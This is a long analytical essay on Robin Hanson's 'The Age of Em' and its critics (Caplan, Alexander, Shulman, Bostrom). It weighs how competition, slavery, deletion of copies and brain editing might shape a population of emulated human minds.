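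Laws like these would change which people employers prefer, but employers would still prefer some people to others. Under the 30% rule, the lineages that did the most with the remaining 70% would spread, along with any whose hobbies made them better at their jobs. Hanson answers that selection would stop only if governments severely limited the number of copies of each person. That is compatible with Hughes's argument, which shows that law could make the most-copied people more pleasant to live among.

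Hanson also doubts that anyone could enforce such laws cheaply. Suppose an emulation costs $1 a year to run, and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation starting a business that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1,000,000 a year to hire them legally. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run emulations efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product should need. The example also supports the premise that money goes to the willing, because the lineages most ready to work for themselves for only their running costs have the most to gain, even where the law forbids it.

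### Whether employers would choose the docile

Hanson's picture of a lively, recognisably human society depends on which people employers prefer. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, asked in a review for Econlib (2016) why employers would not mostly copy "the most 'robot-like' humans", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In a later exchange that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that everything in the book depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that.

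Caplan (2016) later set out his reasoning in five steps. First, most people will not see emulations as human, so the law will not protect them. Second, biological humans will at first control whose brain they copy and what situation the copy wakes up in. Third, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what they can do, especially if the employer has picked them for docility. Fourth, copying removes that ignorance, because an employer can run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and punish every later copy that achieves less. Fifth, kind treatment costs more as the economy grows, and workers bred for docility will not rebel. Caplan concludes that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doubts they would be conscious, so he regards this as a very good outcome for biological humans.

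In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first volunteers must expect their copies to be treated decently, unless people are killed and scanned against their will. This argument applies more to the start of the era than to what follows. Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery could change later, and that the supply of willing people would then hardly matter, because copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every slave job in the economy. The outcome would instead depend on whether slaves produce more than free workers.

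Hanson thinks docile emulations would produce less in most jobs. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity. Passivity correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but it correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which hinders. Threats of pain work for routine physical labour such as rowing a galley or picking cotton, but owners of slaves with complex jobs usually gave them some discretion and a share of what they earned. Hanson estimates that even in the Roman Empire and the American South, slaves made up about 10% of the population. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argues that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to emulations, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* gives the example of the blogger Scott Alexander, who works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes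 long essays on many subjects. Hanson thinks many copies of him, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an emulation economy.

This evidence comes from workers who can resign. If a firm threatened its best programmer today, she would leave, so we can learn little from the absence of such threats about how well they would work on someone who could not leave. Caplan makes this point and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and did build a bomb. But one successful project under terror does not show that terror works better than good pay, and Hanson notes that Soviet and Nazi slave labour generally had low productivity.

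Supervision is another problem for Caplan. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, calculates that a human owner who checks on ordinary emulated workers once a day will see them about once every three or four of their years. He compares these workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers would work for something more like millennia between inspections. An owner could hire emulated overseers, but they would need initiative and judgement, and McCluskey expects them to feel for their staff much as human managers do.

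Copying would let employers settle much of this dispute by trial. A firm could give the same month of work to copies of a meek person and copies of an ambitious one, and keep whichever did better. The better worker would probably vary by job. Meek people might do routine work that is easy to check, while a different sort of person designs products and runs departments. Hanson accepts that full control would be efficient in some parts of a very large economy. Much of this is also consistent with his point about analogy. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians readily recognise them as human.

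### The values that earn the best return

If employers and lenders keep funding the lineages that pay best, the emulations' own values should shift as well. Hanson expects selection to favour people whose values lead them to earn the highest long-term financial return on everything they invest in, including new copies, new skills and their own leisure. He does not predict a race to have the most copies or to live on the least. An emulation can buy a new copy of itself for the price of a computer, so in the long run the lineage with the most wealth can have the most members.

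Suppose three lineages each start with $100 million. The first is reluctant to copy itself and spends its profits on comfort, so its wealth stays the same. The second keeps half its wealth in copies and makes a new one only when it expects a profit, and its wealth grows by 10% a month. The third loves company and immediately puts all its money into copies, so it starts with twice as many as the second. There are not enough good jobs for them, and the lineage loses 5% of its wealth a month. By the fifth month the second lineage has more copies than the third. After a year the first still has $100 million, the second has $314 million and the third has $54 million.

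The same reasoning explains why Hanson does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A lineage wastes hardware if it cuts its members' living standard until their work suffers. It does better to buy anything that would add more to output than spending the same money on another copy. Lineages stop spending on what he calls "frills", which do not pay for themselves in long-run productivity.

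The idea goes back to *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990), which Hanson cites. In their model, people inherit their preferences about work, saving and family size, and population depends on the available resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain.

Lasting reproductive success depends on saving as well as on having children. A family that saves nothing leaves its grandchildren without tools or cleared land, so they have fewer surviving children. A family that saves nearly everything goes hungry in every generation to build more capital than it can use. The golden rule, as economists call it, is the saving rate between these extremes that gives the highest sustainable consumption. Hansson and Stuart find that selection leads people to save at this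 rate, as if a great-grandchild's welfare counted exactly as much as their own.

The model describes present-day humans poorly. Jason Collins points out in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule, and he thinks other factors, such as risks that strike everyone at once, are needed to explain the gap. The model may suit emulations better, because one reason for the gap could be that human generations are slow and human inheritance is loose, and neither would be true of emulations. The model also predicts that the winning preferences depend on the surroundings. Harsh climates, for instance, select for people who like to work and save. Labour laws would be part of an emulation's surroundings, so the theory Hanson relies on also gives Hughes's argument some support.

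Copying should select for even more patience than human reproduction does, because a copy carries everything from the original, while a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Hanson (1997) reports in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, that sexual reproduction in a stable population favours discounting the future by about a factor of two per generation. He cites work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with the greatest possible patience and the most accurate beliefs.

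Emulations would need that patience. If the economy doubles every month, an investor who runs at a thousand times human speed waits 83 subjective years for her money to double, a return of about 0.8% per subjective year. Most people now alive would be tempted to spend the money, and their lineages would fall behind those of people who waited.

Blume and Easley also found that selection favours caution about large risks. For example, a bet that is equally likely to raise a lineage's total wealth by 80% or cut it by 60% gains 10% on average. But a lineage that wins once and loses once has 72% of what it started with, so one that keeps accepting such bets will almost certainly be ruined.

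With small, separate risks, by contrast, selection acts on attitudes to death. Suppose a lineage sends out 1,000 copies at $1 each to try 1,000 unrelated ventures, each with a one-in-ten chance of returning $15. About 900 copies will run out of money and lose their hardware, but the lineage as a whole will get back about $1,500 on the $1,000 it spent. People will turn this opportunity down if they think of losing those copies as 900 deaths, but take it if they think of each loss as like forgetting an evening. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread.

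All this assumes that lineages own wealth and decide for themselves when to copy. If biological investors own the hardware and take most of the earnings as loan repayments, the investors decide when to copy, and an emulation's patience or taste for risk matters only as far as it affects her work. In Caplan's scenario, these traits hardly matter at all. Hanson's account of values therefore fits free, self-financing lineages much better than indebted or enslaved ones.

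### How long a takeover would take

The last premise is that there is enough time. A lineage's growth advantage is the amount by which it multiplies faster than its rivals, and even a respectable advantage works slowly. Suppose a lineage starts at one-millionth the size of all its rivals combined, and grows 2.2-fold each time they double, a gain of 10%. After n doublings its size relative to theirs is

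1.1<sup>n</sup> / 1,000,000

This reaches one, meaning parity, when n = log(1,000,000) / log(1.1), or about 145. At one doubling a month, that takes 12 years. The result depends on both the starting point and the size of the advantage:

| Starting size relative to rivals | Gain per doubling | Doublings to parity | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | About 1,390 | 116 years |
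| One in a million | 10% | 145 | 12 years |
| One in a thousand | 10% | 73 | 6 years |
| One in a million | 100% | 20 | 20 months |
| One in a thousand | 50% | 17 | 17 months |

Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only "a year or two" by the calendar before something else replaces it. That is one or two thousand years for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, but only 12 to 24 monthly doublings. In two years, the lineage with a 10% advantage would grow from one in a million to about ten in a million, a share few would notice. The table also shows why the choice of volunteers matters. If only a thousand people become emulations, an average lineage starts at one in a thousand, which halves the time to parity.

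The monthly doubling is a guess. Hanson assumed that the economy will speed up as much as it did when farming and then industry arrived, which gave a doubling time of one week to one month, and he chose one month for the book. With weekly doublings, the 12 years would fall to just under three. Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls the forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim" and would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so at twice that rate 145 doublings would take nearly 1,100 years.

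A more basic problem with reaching parity in this way is that the economy would run short of land, energy or raw materials long before it had doubled 145 times and become about 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> times as large. Lineages would then have to compete for hardware that already exists.

That kind of competition can be much faster. Suppose an hour on a computer rents for $1.00 and a typical emulation's work in that hour sells for exactly $1.00, so it earns bare subsistence. A new lineage does 3% more work per hour, which it can sell for $1.03, and offers the computer's owner $1.02. Its rivals can't match that offer without losing money, so the owner replaces them as their leases run out. The new lineage can expand without new factories because it only has to transfer a file to each machine. Under the growth formula, a lineage with a 3% gain per doubling would need 467 doublings, or 39 years, to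 go from one in a million to parity. With monthly leases, it could take over its line of work in a few months.

How well this works depends on how close to subsistence the rivals live. A review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and a commenter, apparently Hanson, guesses that 10% would be typical. In the example, the rivals' work would then sell for $1.10 and the newcomer's for about $1.13. If the newcomer insists on keeping ten cents, it can offer only $1.03 for the machine, and a less productive rival who gives up its own ten cents can outbid it. Emulations who own their computers can also stay on them if they are willing to forgo the higher rent a newcomer would pay.

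A lineage's advantage is also likely to be limited to certain jobs, since the best surgeon may be a mediocre lawyer. Hanson thinks that a large family of similar minds would do well in trades such as contract law, where clients value a reputation for reliable, standard work, and worse in trades that need varied ideas. He expects a few lineages to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate each type of product. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he predicts that the top lineages will slowly increase their share of jobs and capital as employers learn who is best at what, and as luck makes some lineages richer than others.

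These speeds can be reconciled if early bidding determines which volunteers fill which jobs, and later gains come from smaller differences that take longer to discover. If the era lasted only a year or two, the early round would matter most. The character of the emulated population would then depend on which people its founders scanned and what the first employers wanted, and the slow refinement of values that Hanson described in 1994 might not get very far.

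### Shulman's superorganisms

A 3% advantage is small compared with what a lineage might gain if its members did not mind being switched off. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would give up their own existence for shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony, and sees several ways it would outdo ordinary workers.

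The simplest way to get more work from emulations is to run them only at their best. People produce much less when they are tired, bored or distracted, and nothing when they are asleep. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it was working best, and start a spur, or one-task copy, from that moment for each short task. If a job takes longer to learn than the peak lasts, the operator could save a new state once the emulation has learned the background, then divide the remaining work into short tasks for spurs.

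Suppose an ordinary emulation works 12 hours a day at an average of two-thirds of its best rate. In 24 hours of computer time, it does the equivalent of 8 hours of peak work. A series of fresh copies would do 24 hours of peak work on the same hardware, three times as much. Shulman expects a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour, which is in line with Hanson's estimate of a twofold or threefold gain for spurs. At subsistence wages, a lineage with that advantage could offer up to three times the usual rent, and emulations who objected to deletion could not afford to stay on the machines.

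Gains from training could build up over time. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best few, and delete the rest to free their computers. It could test changes to the brain model itself the same way. Some of what it learned would apply only to that one mind, so rivals could not use it even if they stole it, and the lineage's lead would grow with every round.

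Deletion also keeps motives stable. An employer can put one saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations until its loyalties are clear, and each new copy will start with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, but members of a superorganism would agree to deletion before that could happen. Many copies could then trust each other and act together without contracts or courts.

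That trust would help to protect trained skills. Whoever pays for those experiments would find it hard to recover the money if every improved worker copied herself until her wage fell to subsistence. Pirates would also have a huge incentive to steal her, since labour would be a far larger part of business costs than software is now. Software companies have the same problem and rely on copyright. Members of a superorganism share an interest in its profits, so they could limit their own numbers to keep up the price of their labour. Such a cartel would be hard to maintain if each copy of the lawyer pursued her own interests.

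Shulman then argues that superorganisms would come to dominate any unregulated market, because at subsistence wages even a modest advantage in productivity lets a lineage outbid the others. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. If economies double within weeks, the permissive country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Only a singleton, Bostrom's term for a global authority strong enough to control the competition, could reliably prevent this.

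He also gives a military example in which one country consists of superorganisms and another of individuals who each want to live. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people in the attacking country would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would see the loss as routine deletion on a larger scale, and could replace its members on hardware captured in the war.

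The benefits Shulman describes require different degrees of loyalty to the group. To use peak-state copies, an employer needs workers who don't mind losing an hour. These workers need not care about their lineage, and might agree in return for money that goes to a surviving copy. Stable motives and self-restraint about copying require members who put the group's aims ahead of their own. Hanson thinks some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. So the economic case is stronger for people who are relaxed about short-lived copies than for people as devoted to their group as ants are to a colony.

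The case for short-lived copies is weaker where deleting them wastes what they learn. Hanson pointed out in the comments at Econlib that in many jobs, workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. Loyalty to the group is also incomplete protection against theft. Hanson worries that pirates who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working, and the copies' loyalty would have to withstand that torture.

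### Whether accepting deletion is inhuman

Competition among unaltered copies could produce superorganisms only if people with suitable minds already exist, and Shulman thinks they do. He appeals first to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than personal identity. Such connections include remembering someone's experiences or carrying out their intentions. Parfit also counted the overlapping chains of these connections that link a person to her later selves. An emulation who agrees with him can regard a nearly identical copy as giving her most of what she wants from survival.

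Shulman supports this with a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Evidently, many thoughtful people can believe that a person survives through a duplicate, even though nobody has altered their brains.

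The survey is weaker evidence about spurs, as Shulman partly concedes. The duplicate remembers everything up to the traveller's last moment, but when an operator deletes a spur, no one is left who remembers its final hour. The remaining copy dates from before the task, so it is the spur's sibling rather than its descendant. Hanson's comparison with a drunken party is closer, since the drinker also wakes up with no memory of the evening and seldom mourns the person who was there. The comparison works best for short tasks. A copy that has spent ten years building a business, and perhaps married, has much more to lose, and someone who readily accepts deletion after a short task might resist it after ten years.

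Shulman's other comparison, to a soldier, does not depend on any theory of identity. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so "a hundred million times" if other copies could take up her life's projects. She can believe that each death is real and still think it worthwhile. People admire this in soldiers, so it would be odd to call it inhuman in an emulation. But soldiers usually hope to come home, and they accept the risk for something they consider far more important than themselves. A copy that dies to finish a routine task, such as a tax return, has no comparable reason unless it cares about its lineage as the soldier cares about her country.

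Accepting deletion is therefore a human attitude, and an emulation who has it can be a selected mind in the full sense. The attitude would be more common than it has ever been if most emulations are spurs, as Hanson expects. Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, observes that it hardly matters whether this view of deletion is correct, because some emulations will hold it and volunteer for the short-lived jobs, and the others will fall behind economically. A population in which nearly everyone accepts deletion could go to war on the terms Shulman describes, even though each member resembles somebody alive today.

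An emulation might also sincerely agree to deletion in the morning, only for her copy to feel differently by the end of the afternoon. Hughes, in the debate with Hanson, mentions David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out duplicates that last 48 hours. The duplicates agonise over whether they are extensions of the original or separate people with a right to life. An employer could test for a change of mind by running the same saved state through the same kind of afternoon many times and watching how the copies behave at the end. But an employer who cared only about output would have no reason to reject a copy that worked well and then begged for another day.

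## Minds edited for work and the survival of leisure

Employers choosing among unaltered copies can't get a worker more willing than the most willing volunteer. They may want one who never gets bored, never daydreams and never asks for another day of life, and there may be nobody like that among a thousand scanned people. An engineer might still be able to make such a worker by editing a brain model. If edited minds did more work on the same hardware, they could outbid unedited minds for it, and any human trait that interfered with work would be at risk.

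### Three edits an employer might want

Scott Alexander makes this argument in his review at Slate Star Codex. He accepts Hanson's assumption that engineers will be able to make small changes to a brain they do not understand. He compares them to someone who knows no web programming but can still work out how to change a page's background colour. Many early edits would imitate psychiatric drugs, but engineers could confine the effect to one small region of the brain, and an emulation has no heart or liver to damage.

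One such edit would weaken sexual desire, which Hanson already thought emulations might suppress. He suggests that the effect could be temporary, perhaps with a switch the emulation controls, and that many of the most productive emulations might accept it. Alexander answers that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already weakens sexual desire, so he expects the edit almost as soon as emulations exist.

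Another edit would imitate stimulants such as Adderall. The main drawbacks of these drugs today are addiction and harm to health, but an operator could restore a damaged emulation from a backup, so an employer would have little reason not to keep every worker on simulated stimulants all day. Alexander worries that workers would then be unable to let their minds drift. He mentions a song about an emulated contract drafter who starts to wonder about philosophy on the job, and he thinks the employer would raise the drafter's dose.

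Alexander's remaining example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. This takes expensive surgery in a biological human but might take only a line of code in an emulation. An emulation that controlled its own reward could feel delighted at any moment, with or without time off. If its employer controlled the reward instead, the emulation might come to want only to finish its current task.

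For any of this to happen, useful edits must exist, somebody must find them, their benefits must outweigh their drawbacks, and at least one lineage must be free and willing to use them. Alexander thinks the last condition is easy to meet, because employers who horrify 99% of the population can copy the other 1%. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) likewise assumes that some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply faster.

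Researchers would have a strong motive to look for edits. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, a reader imagines an edit that lets an emulation do the same work with 10% less computing power. The researchers license it for 5% of each edited worker's wages. Edited workers still cost less than their rivals, so they take over the industry, and the researchers collect 5% of its wages until somebody finds a better edit.

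### What breaks and daydreams contribute

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mostly asks whether the edits would do more good than harm. He thinks Alexander underrates how well human minds already work. Human desires and habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects engineers to repair and reuse them more often than discard them. A wandering mind neglects the task in front of it, but it also searches for hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who think only about their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Breaks seem to raise output however motivated a worker is, so workers edited not to want breaks would still need them.

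The figures in *The Age of Em*, which Slate Star Codex quotes, show how much depends on this last point. Mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. Someone who works for an hour therefore ends it at 94% of her best rate and needs six minutes to recover. If performance kept falling at the same steady rate all day, four kinds of worker would compare as follows:

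| Worker | Output as a share of a tireless worker's |
|---|---|
| Rests for six minutes after every hour | 88% |
| Has lost the wish to rest, but still tires, over a 12-hour day | 64% |
| Gives way to a fresh copy every hour | 97% |
| Does not tire at all | 100% |

Removing a worker's fatigue would raise output by about 13% over a worker who takes breaks, but removing only the wish to rest would make the worker less productive. Whether engineers could remove fatigue itself depends on what it is. *Thinking too hard can make you tired, scientists say* (Millson, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers analysed the brain chemistry of two groups of people, one doing easy mental tasks for roughly a working day and the other doing harder versions. If tiredness comes from a substance that builds up during hard thought, engineers could reset its level in the model. They would have to be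 more careful if the build-up also did something useful, such as stopping a person from persisting with a bad plan.

Copying already provides most of the benefit of editing out fatigue. An employer who starts a fresh copy every hour gets 97% of a tireless worker's output, so a perfect cure for fatigue would add only about 3%. At subsistence wages, even 3% could be enough for edited minds to win a line of work. But an employer with cheap one-task spurs would gain less from editing than Alexander's examples suggest, at least where the problem is tiredness or boredom.

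Spurs also weaken part of Hanson's reply. A copy that will run for an hour does not need a marriage or a good reputation at the office, and it does no harm if it fails to notice an opportunity for next year. An employer could keep an unedited original, with its friendships and wandering attention, and switch on the stimulant and switch off sexual desire only in the spurs. If spurs did most of the work, as Hanson expects, most minds running at any moment would then be edited.

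### Finding edits by trial and error

Engineers who do not understand the brain would have to find most edits by trial and error. Today, researchers can rarely open a living brain, and ethics committees restrict what they may do to it. Alexander expects both obstacles to disappear. Researchers could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and use saved states to restore any that died.

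How quickly this would work depends on how brains respond to change. Hanson argues that their complexity limits useful changes to a modest set. If every part of a brain depends on many others, an edit that sharpens attention may spoil memory or judgement, and nearly all random changes will do harm. But brains can survive a great deal of damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and many of those children later walk, talk and attend school. Some experiments report that weak electrical stimulation improves performance at narrow tasks.

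The children's recovery shows that a brain can work in many altered forms, so a researcher could try many edits without wrecking the mind. But it does not show that many of those forms work better than the original.

The amount of work needed to find useful edits depends mainly on how rare they are. Suppose the output of identical copies varies by about 10% from one day's work to another, and one edit in 10,000 raises it by 1%. To detect such a small gain, researchers might need to run about 2,000 copies with each edit for a day. Testing all 10,000 edits would then take 20 million days of work, or about 55,000 years. But in a lineage with a billion members, a 1% gain would add as much output as 10 million extra workers, enough to make up for the work spent on the search in two days. If only one edit in 10 trillion helped, the same search would occupy all billion members for about 55,000 years.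 Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

A one-day trial can also mislead. An edit might raise output today but leave the worker reckless or friendless after five years, and researchers would have to run copies for five subjective years to find out. Fast hardware would reduce the calendar time, but they would still have to pay for the computing. So trial and error should find edits for short, repetitive tasks much sooner than edits for managers or scientists, whose mistakes take years to show.

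Researchers could also start with changes they have some reason to expect will work. Evolution has had a long time to try simple improvements to the brain, so most that remain should be hard to find, except where an emulation's circumstances differ from our ancestors', as they obviously do for sex and parenthood. Hanson accepts this in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, saying that emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" of evolution and keep them "even when those desires are no longer functional". His argument that human habits are useful is therefore weakest for the desires that Alexander expects employers to remove first.

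The two men disagree less than their exchange suggests. Hanson assumes a thousand useful edits by the time wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, but may well have weaker inclinations toward art, sex or parenting. If all thousand edits suited the same worker and each raised her output by 0.1%, together they would multiply it by 2.7. This holds only if the edits do not interfere with each other, which is disputed because it depends on how entangled brains are.

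Hanson expects the larger changes to come slowly. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he writes that engineers would look mainly for edits that make emulations better at their existing jobs, and that most edits would be small, so minds and jobs would change together. The emulations would do much of this research themselves. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, on Overcoming Bias, he says they would be better at modifying brain models than humans would have been without them. A change that seems slow to emulations thinking a thousand times faster than humans could still be over within a few calendar years.

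### Docile workers and the reward switch

Hanson's main reply to Caplan's forecast of docile slaves was that such workers would do complex jobs badly. Some of that disadvantage might disappear if engineers could edit a worker's loyalties or switch her feelings of reward on and off.

According to Hanson's summary in Overcoming Bias, Caplan thinks these workers would be very docile. Only disappointing their masters would upset them. They would form groups only when ordered to, never disagree with each other and never need to make excuses. They would be easy to manage, but they would not tell a manager that a plan was going to fail. A firm that makes the same product every day could do without such warnings more easily than one that designs new products.

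In Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares owning a worker outright with holding her debt, where she owes a payment but chooses her own job and home. He thinks debt would serve an investor about as well as ownership in typical jobs. Caplan accepts that slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats, but thinks they did so because they could not tell what each person could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have had to kill 90% of his workers. Trial runs with copies would remove this problem.

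Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complains that Hanson's review of the literature on slavery was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong. For example, Hanson gives about 10% as the enslaved share of the population in the American South, but it was about a third in the slave states according to the 1860 census. Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers valued docility, but he did find that they paid more for someone sold with a guarantee against running away, which is close to paying for docility.

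Hanson's economic argument is better. He points out that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an emulation. Suppose an emulation's hardware costs $1.00 an hour and her work sells for $1.10. An owner who takes everything she earns above that cost gets ten cents an hour, and he has to pay for supervision out of it. If slavery makes her 10% less productive, her work sells for 99 cents and the owner loses money.

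Editing could change this calculation. An emulation who sincerely wants to please her owner needs little supervision and does not hold back effort, so the owner might keep the whole ten cents. Alexander considers having someone else control your reward centres worse than slavery, because a slave can at least resent her owner. But an owner with that control still has to decide when to give a reward. If he rewards a worker for every page of a contract, she will write long contracts. A desire to do the job well would be worth more to him than a desire for the reward, but it would probably be much harder to install, because engineers would have to change what the worker cares about without understanding how her brain represents it.

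### All work and no fun

Even if every emulation were free, competition might leave little room for anything except work. Bostrom supposes, in a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", that the minds who multiply fastest spend their lives in "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They may be fully conscious, but they do none of the things people do for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, playing games, falling in love and raising children. Our taste for these activities helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that it will remain an advantage. He uses the scenario to challenge the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, not to predict what will happen.

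Bostrom calls beings who keep consciousness and leisure eudaemonic agents. Their numbers might not fall, even as their share of the population and its wealth shrank every year. He would still call that a disaster, because the other agents would be using resources that could have supported better lives.

One hope is that art and play would survive as advertising. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since a weak bird cannot afford to carry one. A person who writes a good poem or gives a lavish party may likewise be showing intelligence or wealth that others can't observe directly. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would save what we value:

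- Much display in nature exists to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce by copying.
- Better ways to prove one's qualities may appear. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.
- Some displays have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

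The point about auditing seems especially strong for emulations, because an employer can check the records of a thousand earlier copies or run a trial with a new one, and would learn little more from poetry the emulation wrote. Hanson also expects emulations to show off less than we do, because they are poorer and know each other better. The point about mates is less decisive, since people also try to impress allies and rivals, and emulations would still have both.

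### Why play might last

In Overcoming Bias' *Play Will Persist*, Hanson argues that play is useful. Foragers and farmers lived near subsistence and still had music, stories, teasing and sport. Biologists find play in marsupials, birds, turtles, lizards, fish and even some invertebrates, nearly all of which have lived under fierce competition. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily energy on play, and it can kill them. The researcher Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just before. Hanson reasons that something so common must bring large benefits if it uses this much energy and is this dangerous. Play helps animals and people practise skills and discover new ways to do things. People also use it to build trust, settle who ranks above whom, and hint at things they would not say directly. Hanson thinks emulations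 would need all of this, at least early in their era.

Some of the same evidence suggests that play might not survive. Hanson quotes a passage saying that many groups of animals later reduced or lost play, so evolution can remove it when it stops being useful. Another passage says that playful animals tend to have at least enough food. An emulation on subsistence wages never feels hungry, but it still has to pay rent for every hour it spends playing.

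Commenters on Overcoming Bias doubt the comparison with animals and farmers. One says adult animals play much less than young ones because they have less to learn. Another says a tiger rests after eating because further hunting would only waste energy, and that religious holidays protected farmers from working all the time. An emulation, by contrast, comes with its skills already learned and can sell another hour of work whenever it likes. One reply is that humans keep youthful traits, including play, throughout life because what is useful to other animals when they are young is also useful to adult humans. The tiger comparison weakens Hanson's argument from history. In the past, many people on subsistence incomes had free time because nobody would have paid much for it. His argument that play is useful does not depend on that history.

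Brain research does not settle how easily an employer could remove the urge to play. According to National Geographic's *Why adults need to make time for playtime*, the drive starts in the brain stem, one of the oldest parts of the nervous system, and a rat still wants to play after losing its entire cerebral cortex. Hanson expects the features we share with most mammals to be among the last to disappear, because so much else has developed around them. But a drive with a known location might be one of the easier ones to switch off.

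Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that the practical reasons for sleep and play may not apply to minds without biological origins. But an emulation copies a brain that evolved to need both, so it would keep needing them until someone found a safe way to edit out the need.

Play may also survive, and be as useful as Hanson says, without taking up much computer time. Slate Star Codex describes an emulation that spends every day on holiday. Each morning an employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of continual holidays and starts the day cheerful, but at any moment 99.9% of the emulations are working. Play could build trust within teams in the same way. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, so the members could get to know each other once, over games and dinners, and each new copy of the team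 would start out as friends.

### Whether a life of work has lost what matters

Alexander thinks a world of heavily edited workers would be hardly better than an economy with no people in it. The workers might be conscious, he writes in Slate Star Codex, but "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". He admits that a utilitarian would struggle to object to people who are truly happy to work 18 hours a day. He objects anyway, because he thinks people value more than comfort and full employment, and says he would defend his values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

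Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that most of the people we admire today are workaholics, Alexander among them, so we should be able to value emulations like them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only leisure has value, but Alexander worries mainly about workers who can no longer think of anything but work. A surgeon who spends 80 hours a week in the operating theatre can still fall in love, regret a missed birthday or decide to retire. We may admire her partly because she gives up other things she wants, which a surgeon edited so that she cannot want anything but work would not be doing.

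The line between work and play is also less sharp than either man suggests. Gray writes in *#25. Why Hunter-Gatherers' Work Was Play* that hunter-gatherers had no idea of work as toil, and that they hunted, cooked and mended huts because they wanted to. If emulations felt the same way about their jobs, a world with hardly any leisure might contain much of what Bostrom fears losing, such as the pleasure of discovery or of doing something difficult with friends. This seems more plausible for a research team than for the drab, repetitive work in Bostrom's scenario.

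Hanson himself is "not thrilled" by the prospect of a mostly-work world. In *Work, Play Extremes* on Overcoming Bias, he says its main drawback is the fun that people miss. He fears a mostly-play world more, because people absorbed in games and drugs might stop investing or having children, and humanity could dwindle. That is a reason to prefer mostly work to mostly play, but it does not show that a world of work is good, and people who could coordinate might choose a mixture instead.

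At the end of *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks readers to consider the emulations' world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. This is a fair request for selected minds, whose love of work is their own. The testimony of edited minds deserves much less weight, because an employer who can install a love of tedious work may be able to install contentment too.

The same person before the edit would be a better judge. Bostrom suggests that an emulation could copy itself before changing anything and give the copy authority to reverse the change within a set time if the result seemed worse. The unedited copy could talk to its altered twin, watch it work, and decide whether it would want to live that way. A lineage that followed this rule would sometimes reject edits that raised its output, and would then have to compete for hardware with lineages that accepted them.

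## Minds split into parts or replaced by other software

The employer of an edited worker still pays to run a whole mind, and might prefer to pay only for the part that does the job. Bostrom described where that preference could lead in a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which competition gradually produces an economy without any whole human minds.

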